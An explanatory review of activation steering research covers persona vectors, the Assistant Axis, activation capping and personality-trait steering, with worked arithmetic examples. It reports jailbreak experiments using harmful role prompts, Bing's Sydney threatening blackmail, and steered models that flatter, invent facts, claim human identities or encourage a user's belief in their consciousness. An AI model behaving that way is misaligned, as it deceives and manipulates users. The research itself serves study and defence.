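# Activation steering of persona, tone and expertise in language models, and what it shows about reasoning

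## How a model's internal state is read and shifted

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves as it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. A researcher picks a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers and adds some amount of it as the model writes. Researchers have used the technique to make models more flattering, more extraverted or warmer, to push them towards a chemist's expertise, and to make their written reasoning read more like a conversation. Test accuracy sometimes changes too, and it takes care to decide whether this is evidence about how the model reasons.

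### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that researchers used in some early steering experiments, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

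A layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Neither step overwrites the activation. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

h → h + attention(normalised h)

h → h + feed-forward(normalised h)

The running total h is called the residual stream, a view of the transformer that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). "Normalised" means that each step works on a copy of h rescaled to a standard size, which will help explain why strong steering fails. After the last layer, the model converts h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next piece of text.

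Layers communicate through this shared total. *Talking Heads* found that in two language models, early layers wrote information into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read it from there. Steering relies on this too. When a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, the residual stream carries it towards the output, and it becomes part of the input to every later layer.

### Why a direction might mean something

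An activation with 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many high-level concepts as directions. For example, moving an activation in one direction might make the text more joyful, whatever its subject. An older form of the idea comes from word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

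There is decent evidence that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, but this is still a hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work that recovered places and dates from activations with linear methods, and other work that found a direction separating true statements from false ones across many topics. However, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to features that need more than one dimension, and to superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. If that is right, steering along one direction also slightly shifts features with nearby directions, and a vector for warmth may change other traits a little. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and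 Activation Steering* that it is unclear precisely why steering works.

### Finding a direction from contrasting prompts

The commonest recipe is difference in means. Run the model on a set of texts that show some property, record the activations at one layer, and average them. Do the same for texts that lack the property. Then subtract:

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

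The result v is the steering vector. Everything the two sets share should ideally cancel out, leaving only the property, so the quality of the vector depends heavily on how closely the sets match. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, matched them very closely by using multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, the only place where the two prompts differed, and averaged the difference over all the questions.

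Other researchers use looser contrasts. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) finds a direction for an occupation by comparing 128 prompts that someone in that role might type with 128 general instructions. A vector built this way will contain the subject matter of the prompts as well as anything that might be called expertise, because subtraction doesn't separate the two.

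The strength of steering also depends on the layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at and around layer 13. When they plotted activations for refusing and complying answers, the two groups were mixed together at layer 9 and visibly separate at layer 10. Choosing two prompt sets whose activations are far apart does not seem to help. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found essentially no correlation (r = −0.045) between how far apart the two sets were and how well the resulting vector steered.

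### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

To use difference in means, a researcher must already know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their version has two parts.

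The encoder decides how strongly each dictionary entry, or feature, is active for a given activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each dᵢ is a feature's decoder vector, its direction in activation space. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty forces sparsity, because without it the SAE could activate every feature slightly and no single activation would mean much.

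The largest dictionary in that work had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE gives an approximate and incomplete account of what the activations contain.

Features come without names, so each one is labelled by looking at the passages where it is most active and guessing what they have in common. With millions of features, another language model usually does this and writes a short label. To check how well descriptions fit, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about a thousand activating passages for each of four hand-picked features, from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). The descriptions fitted well where a feature was strongly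 active and less well where it was weakly active. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. Because a label is a guess from examples about what activates a feature, it can be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a feature that separates reasoning from other text may only be responding to a word like "wait".

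### Adding and removing a direction

Once there is a vector v, from either method, steering is one line of arithmetic at the chosen layer:

h' = h + s·v

The number s is the steering strength. A positive s pushes the model towards the property, a negative s pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Ablation removes the direction. Let v̂ be v rescaled to length one. The dot product v̂ · h is the projection of h onto v̂, meaning how far h extends along that direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

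h' = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

An example with two-number activations illustrates each operation. Two warm replies give activations (5, 8) and (7, 6), which average to (6, 7). Two neutral replies give (2, 4) and (4, 2), which average to (3, 3). Subtracting the neutral average from the warm one gives v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The new activation to be read and shifted is h = (4, 2).

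| Operation | Result | Projection onto v̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| Add, s = 1 | (7, 6) | 9.0 |
| Add, s = 2 | (10, 10) | 14.0 |
| Subtract, s = −1 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| Ablate | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

The warm average projects to 9.2 and the neutral average to 4.2. Adding v once therefore moves a fairly neutral activation to about where the warm ones are, and adding it twice moves it outside the range of the examples. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which is well below the neutral average here. If a model gets worse after ablation, it may have needed the direction, or the edit may have left it with activations unlike any it normally produces.

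The part of h perpendicular to v̂ has length 2 in every row of the table. The edit itself changes h only along v̂. Side effects come from the later layers and from whatever else v contained.

Researchers often "clamp" an SAE feature, holding it at a fixed value c regardless of the text. This also adds a multiple of the direction dᵢ to h, but the strength varies from token to token: h' = h + (c − fᵢ(h))·dᵢ.

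### Steering strength and the point where text breaks

If s is too small, steering has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the text breaks down because almost no difference between prompts remains after normalisation. Take h = (4, 2) and an activation from a very different prompt, (1, 5). They are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.20, 0.98) when rescaled to length one. If we add 200 times v to each original activation and then rescale, both become (0.60, 0.80) to two decimal places.

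Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this happens in real transformers. As the strength grows, the output stops depending on the prompt and settles on tokens determined by the vector. At a strength of 200, their vector for joy made "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" some of the likeliest next tokens, and their vector for sycophancy did the same for "you", "superior" and "brilliant". For moderate strengths, they analysed a simplified model, in which most tokens become more likely as the strength grows and then less likely. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a usable range where concept words are likely but the output can still vary. Tests on eleven models showed the same pattern.

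They also showed that steering always harms the model's performance to some degree. When the steering strength s is close to zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of s. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the added error to about a quarter, which is a fair argument for using the smallest strength that works.

As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, the trait became stronger in the text and then weaker, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found that the concept's presence rose to a plateau. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured only whether the concept was present, while Bas and Novak graded how well a response expressed the trait. Incoherent text about happiness could pass the first test and fail the second. Even the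 plateau data had dips where the output became mostly punctuation.

The risk of failure depends on more than steering strength. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* sorted the failures of Llama 3.1 8B into endless repetition and truncated answers, and found that the risk depended on the behaviour and on whether the steering vector was added or subtracted. Steering only the early tokens of a reply reduced collapse and kept the effect. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the strength separately for each input, according to how far its activation already lies from the usual range.

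Multipliers cannot be compared directly between papers. Panickssery and colleagues generated their sample answers with multipliers of 2 and −2, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues used multipliers up to 200. A vector twice as long needs half the multiplier to produce the same shift, and activations differ in size between models and layers. To tell whether a multiplier is strong, one must know the length of the steering vector v and the typical length of the activation h.

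### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the text a model reads, while fine-tuning changes its weights through further training, and that change lasts until someone undoes it. Steering leaves both the text and the weights unchanged. Its strength can be adjusted, and it can be turned off at any token. It also takes less compute than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

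Combining a system prompt with a steering vector can shift a model's answers more than either does alone. On questions about corrigibility (here, willingness to accept being changed), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised that to 0.79, adding the vector without the prompt raised it to 0.83, and using both raised it to 0.93. For sycophancy, the same procedure lowered the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

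Bigelow and colleagues have an account of why the two add up. Suppose the model's output reflects some degree of belief that it should be acting out a persona. Then the log-odds of that belief, the logarithm of the odds for it against the odds for anything else, split into two terms:

log-odds = (how likely the persona was to start with) + (evidence for it in the prompt)

Examples in the prompt add to the second term, and steering shifts the first. Fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on five persona datasets, this formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicts sudden jumps. Raising the log-odds from −5 to −3 moves the probability from under 1% to about 5%, while raising them from −1 to +1 moves it from 27% to 73%. A vector may therefore seem to do nothing in one prompt because the log-odds there are far from zero.

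Whether steering or prompting works better depends on the target. For expressing personality traits, Bas and Novak's steered model averaged 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for the same model with a prompt. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. They conclude that steering shifts dispositions but does not supply facts. These results come from one small model steered at one layer, and the steered text was much less coherent on average (49.3 against about 88).

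### A short history

Earlier researchers had shifted a model's activations with a classifier (2020) or searched for steering vectors by gradient descent (2022). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues instead subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, with no optimisation. Adding the difference between "Love" and "Hate" made the model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Contrastive activation addition followed in December 2023 and averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try the SAE version for 24 hours with *Golden Gate Claude*, a Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it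 suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied difference in means to character traits. Researchers now use these methods to control models' output and, increasingly, to test what a given direction does inside them.

### Measuring what changed

Most studies of model personality use the Big Five traits from psychology: openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Psychologists usually measure these with a questionnaire, such as Costa and McCrae's 1992 NEO inventory, in which people rate how well statements describe them. Researchers can give a model the same kind of statement and record its answer, or the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but this only measures how the model describes itself. In the persona datasets in Bigelow and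 colleagues' work, "Yes" matches the persona for half the items, because otherwise a vector that only made the model say "Yes" more often would seem to change its personality.

When there are thousands of free-text replies, a model judge, which is a second language model with a scoring guide, normally scores them. Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 to give separate scores from 0 to 100 for trait, coherence and relevance. They warn that a judge may give caricatures higher scores because an exaggerated trait is easier to spot than a realistic one. Checking the judge against people helps. *Persona Cartography* (2026) measures models on the Big Five personality traits, calibrates its judge against a human-validated panel, and adds multiple-choice tests for each trait.

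*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines a judge's score with the projection of the activations onto the persona vector and the model's decisions, such as how much money it shared in a Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The decisions are the most informative of the three measures for steering. A higher projection at the steered layer partly reflects the added vector itself, as in the table above, where each step of s raised the projection by exactly 5.

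Accuracy mostly means the score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with more questions that take several steps to work out and up to ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to around 10%. MMLU scores from different papers can measure different things. Potertì and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it made most likely as the next token. Panickssery and colleagues cut the questions down to two options and reported the average probability of the right one, so guessing would score 50%. In both cases the model answers without first writing a reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), so a vector could raise the score by making the right letter more likely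 without improving any step of the model's reasoning.

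## Character traits and the default assistant persona

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, a character that developers shape in post-training, after the model's initial training on large amounts of text. They can slip out of this character, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023 when it took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail. Two studies that share an author, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, look for such changes in a model's activations. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic, finds a separate direction for each character trait. *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), compares hundreds of characters and finds one main direction that separates the assistant from most of the others.

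### From a trait's name to a vector

Chen and colleagues automated difference in means, so a researcher needs to supply only a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, a set of questions and a scoring guide. For impoliteness, one prompt might demand harsh replies and the other polite ones. The questions don't ask for the trait directly. For example, one question for "evil" is what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

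The model under study answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. A model told to be evil can refuse or write nonsense, so GPT-4.1-mini scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same procedure, keeps only replies that score at least 50 on both. The pipeline averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, then takes the difference in means between replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite. This gives one vector per layer. To choose a layer, the researchers steered at every fourth one and kept the most effective.

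Panickssery and colleagues compared prompts that differed by a single letter, but here whole replies differ, so the vector includes every difference between a villain's reply and a helpful one, including vocabulary and tone. The system prompt is also still in the context, so attention can carry information from it into every token of the reply.

The pipeline sometimes produces no vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model refused to write evil replies whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no such replies to average. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. The original model then showed the trait, although some refusals still appeared in its reasoning trace.

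Other researchers have since made similar vectors for the Big Five and for stages of problem solving.

### Steering for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Anthropic tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the evil vector made the models write about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. The researchers also varied the system prompt from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection of the model's activations onto the trait's vector, measured before the reply began, predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

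In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) reran the steering on the same two models, at the layers Chen and colleagues had recommended, to see how it affected coherence. They combined 20 questions not used to make the vectors with the ten system prompts for each trait, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies for trait and coherence. Coherence fell whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, but it fell sooner and more steeply with amplification.

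They also calculated how strongly steering could bring out a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. Under system prompts that discouraged the trait, Qwen's trait scores within that range averaged only 14.3 for evil and 22.7 for sycophancy, and Llama's averaged 26.4 for hallucination. Higher trait scores came with less coherent text.

MMLU scores hardly reflected this damage. They fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. This is probably because multiple-choice questions need only a short answer, while incoherence shows up in longer passages. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that steering has left a model's abilities intact.

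In a different experiment, Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, including sets of wrong answers to maths problems. They then subtracted the vector for that trait as the model ran. This weakened the trait but could also lower the model's MMLU score.

Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. The evil vector already supplied the shift, so training needed to change the weights less in that direction, and the finished model largely avoided the trait with little or no loss on MMLU. Chen and colleagues also used projections onto the vectors to flag training examples likely to shift the model toward a trait, including some that a model judge had missed.

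### Traits that a model already shows

Steering has little room to raise a trait that the model already shows strongly. Zeng and colleagues ran the pipeline on 53 traits and sorted them by how the model behaved before and after steering. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added little, steerable if the score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable otherwise.

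| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

Steering had its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models do not show by default. All nine traits for working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and goal-orientation, were natural in both models. If a vector for one of these seems to have no effect, the vector may still work, but the trait score may already be near its maximum without steering.

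When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two trait vectors at once, some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other, but this never happened in a pair that included a natural trait.

### Reducing 275 characters to a few components

Lu and colleagues started with whole characters. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive, and write five system prompts for each. They tested three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, so it gave 1,200 replies per role.

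A model judge sorted replies into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still identified as an AI) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations for the other two separately, so one role could yield two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors. For the default assistant, they asked the same questions with either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself".

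They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise many vectors with a few directions, called components. PCA subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the vectors differ most. Each later component is perpendicular to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

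These components describe differences between characters. They accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

The leading component runs from roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan. Roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of this component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues concluded that the leading component roughly measures similarity to the assistant. Later components are harder to name and vary more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it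 runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

For most experiments they used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

axis = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

The difference in means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component at the middle layer of every model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means because the leading component may not isolate the assistant in every model, and it didn't clearly do so in Llama 3.1 70B.

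Some of this structure forms before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and added it to their base versions, which have had no post-training. The base models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive and professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often with religious and spiritual callings. Trait vectors also form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B and could extract vectors after 0.22% of its pretraining. Vectors from early in training still steered the finished chat model.

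### Steering towards and away from the assistant

To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, in which models usually still identify themselves as an AI. They gave each model a role and asked questions such as "What is your name?" while steering away from the assistant end. The models then dropped their AI identity more often. Qwen, as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama divided about evenly between the two. At the strongest settings, Llama and Gemma switched to theatrical, mystical prose.

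Steering towards the assistant made jailbreaks succeed significantly less often, and steering away made them succeed slightly more often. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into giving help that its developers trained it to withhold. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each combining a harmful role with a question. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to 65.3% to 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without the roles.

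Refusals rose only a little, and only in some models. Most steered replies were harmless, but some did not address the question. For example, when Qwen was playing a hacker and was asked about evading detection on unsecured systems, the steered model recommended multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. The judge's harm score cannot be used to distinguish a model that has recognised a bad request from one that has lost track of what the user wants.

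### Conversations that cause drift

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis during a conversation. To study it, they had three other language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each simulated user had 100 conversations of each kind with each target model, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The researchers then projected the average activation of each reply onto the axis.

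Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end, as did most writing conversations. Gemma moved away from it somewhat during writing, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature caused much larger shifts in all three models, whichever model played the user.

A reply's position on the axis depended most on the user message just before it, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A regression using only the meaning of that message could predict much of the variation in the reply's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but very little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept replies near the assistant persona. Replies fell furthest from it when users disclosed distress or pressed the model to describe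 its experience, as in "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

A conversation can also move a model back toward the assistant persona. In one conversation, a jailbreak put Qwen in the role of a broker who helped with insider trading. After the user asked enough practical questions, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

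A model's position on the axis is somewhat related to its safety. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with role prompts and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer on the second turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

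### Activation capping

Constant steering shifts every activation, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection onto the Assistant Axis falls too low. Write v̂ for the axis rescaled to length one and τ for the lowest projection allowed. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the projections in a large set of replies, some from the default assistant and some in other roles, and choose τ from that range.
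2. At each token, calculate the current projection, v̂ · h.
3. If the projection is τ or higher, leave the activation alone.
4. If it is lower, add just enough of v̂ to raise it to τ.
5. Repeat this at several neighbouring layers.

One formula covers steps 2 to 4:

h' = h − min(v̂ · h − τ, 0) v̂

In the earlier example, v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 2), so the projection is 4. If τ is 6, the formula adds 2v̂ and gives (5.2, 3.6), whose projection is 6. Although the method is called a cap, here it sets a minimum, so the activation (7, 6), whose projection is already 9, stays the same.

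The best value of τ was the 25th percentile of the projections, which was close to the average for the default assistant. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%, according to Lu and colleagues, although the figure in Anthropic's summary is roughly 50%.

Capping did not lower overall performance on four tests: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU-Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for school-level maths and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. However, Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many options on these same tests and the jailbreak prompts, so new questions might give less favourable results. They also turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it writes a long reasoning trace before answering, so they did not test whether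 capping affects that kind of reasoning.

The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned family members were worried. Without capping, Qwen said, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and did not encourage the belief. These are individual examples with simulated users, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure how often it would happen.

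A capping threshold set in English does not carry over to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. The default assistant lay above the English threshold only in English, so capping at that threshold would alter the model's ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages, with larger shifts for languages that have less text online.

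The behavioural difference was much smaller than one might expect from the geometry. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant persona in nine languages, using each language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than using the English axis.

### One vector per trait or one main axis

A persona vector is useful when a researcher knows which trait matters. The sycophancy vector, for example, can be used to measure sycophancy specifically and to reduce it. The Assistant Axis doesn't require a list of traits, so it could reveal that a model has moved into a character that no one had thought to test for. But it doesn't show whether that character is harmful. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

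The two approaches also overlap. Lu and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' method to make vectors for 240 traits and compared them with the axis. The vectors for "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" pointed towards the assistant end, while those for "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away from it. The trait vectors are therefore not fully independent controls, since adding the one for "dramatic" also moves a model away from the assistant.

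The assistant axis captures only part of a model's character. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a different main direction among social roles, from small-scale to large-scale, and finds further structure beyond it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) studies how readily models defer to a source labelled as verified. In five model families, the direction for this deference was almost perpendicular to the assistant axis (cosine similarity within 0.06 of zero). Removing the assistant axis barely changed how often models followed an incorrect source, so a model can evidently stay in its assistant character and still make this error. Removing the authority direction reduced such errors by 14.6 to 52.8 percentage points in the four families where the removal worked.

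### Is the direction the trait, or something that travels with it?

Steering experiments show that adding a vector is enough to raise a model judge's rating of a trait. The vector may also contain other things, and the model may not rely on it when the trait appears without steering. Anthropic's results provide some evidence that the model does rely on it, because subtracting a vector weakened traits that fine-tuning had produced. They provide less evidence about what else the vector contains.

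Some of the extra content may do nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with a short piece of algebra. For a small steering strength s, the change in the model's output scores is approximately s·Jv, where the matrix J records how each score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that the later layers ignore some vector u, so that Ju = 0. Then:

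J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

If a vector u has no effect on the model's behaviour, adding it to a steering vector v changes the direction of v but not its effect. Infinitely many vectors could therefore pass the same steering test. This is a good reason not to read too much into cosine similarities between steering vectors, but it does not undermine the behavioural results.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. For sentiment in Llama, a difference-in-means vector and a PCA vector pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but produced similar scores. The scores might be similar simply because neither vector has much effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give a better example because they compared steered text with unsteered text. Their earliest trait vectors steered effectively even though they had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

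Extra content in a vector is a bigger problem when it affects the output. Sycophancy, for example, covers agreeing with both false statements and opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) made a vector for each. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B-IT but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama, the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59%, while the factual vector changed it by only 19%. A single "sycophancy vector" for Llama would therefore mix two largely separate behaviors.

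*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for general roles could rival a vector designed to change sycophancy. A drop in sycophancy might therefore come from a broader change in character.

Persona vectors seem to contain components that the trait does not need. Izawa and colleagues examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention step. In each of their two models, three heads in one layer contributed especially strongly to the persona vectors. Steering only those heads in Qwen raised the average humour score from 17.8 to 60.7 while coherence stayed at 80 or more, so much of the usual loss of coherence seems to come from other parts of the vector. However, the same three heads were important for all six traits tested, from evil to humour. They may control style in general, in a different way for each trait.

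The Assistant Axis has a similar problem with style. The default assistant writes plain explanations, unlike bards and ghosts, so subtracting one average from the other captures a difference in style as well as character. That could explain why coding replies score high and replies to distressed users score low. Style is probably not the whole explanation, since steering also made Qwen invent a human biography, and capping changed the advice models gave. Researchers could separate style from character by comparing plain-spoken villains with assistants who write in flowery prose.

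The evil vector may contain some of the Assistant Axis. A system prompt for evil replies requires the model to play a character, while the opposite prompt requires something close to the default assistant, so the difference between them could include role-play in general. *Authority Bias in Language Models* subtracted the part of its authority direction that lay along the Assistant Axis and found that the remainder still worked. The same subtraction could be used to test an evil vector. If the vector lost much of its effect, that would suggest it had worked partly by taking the model out of its assistant role.

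## Steering the Big Five personality traits

The Big Five traits are meant to describe a whole personality, whereas vectors for evil or sycophancy each target one fault. Researchers have therefore tried to steer each trait separately, so that a user could make a model more extraverted without changing its conscientiousness. This is difficult because the trait directions often overlap. Success is also hard to judge because the usual evidence is a questionnaire, and steering may change a model's answers without changing its behavior in other tasks.

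### Adding and subtracting traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used Chen and colleagues' pipeline to make ten persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each trait. Extraversion, for example, has an "outgoing" vector and a "solitary" one. They steered the model as it answered new questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. Three human experts rated a sample of 200 replies, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91 on average. These are the scores for five of the vectors:

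| Vector | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |

The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability, as with the "natural" traits in Zeng and colleagues' study. Steering barely made it more self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. That explanation may apply only to this model, because their vector for low agreeableness scored 4.75 out of 5 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a different test.

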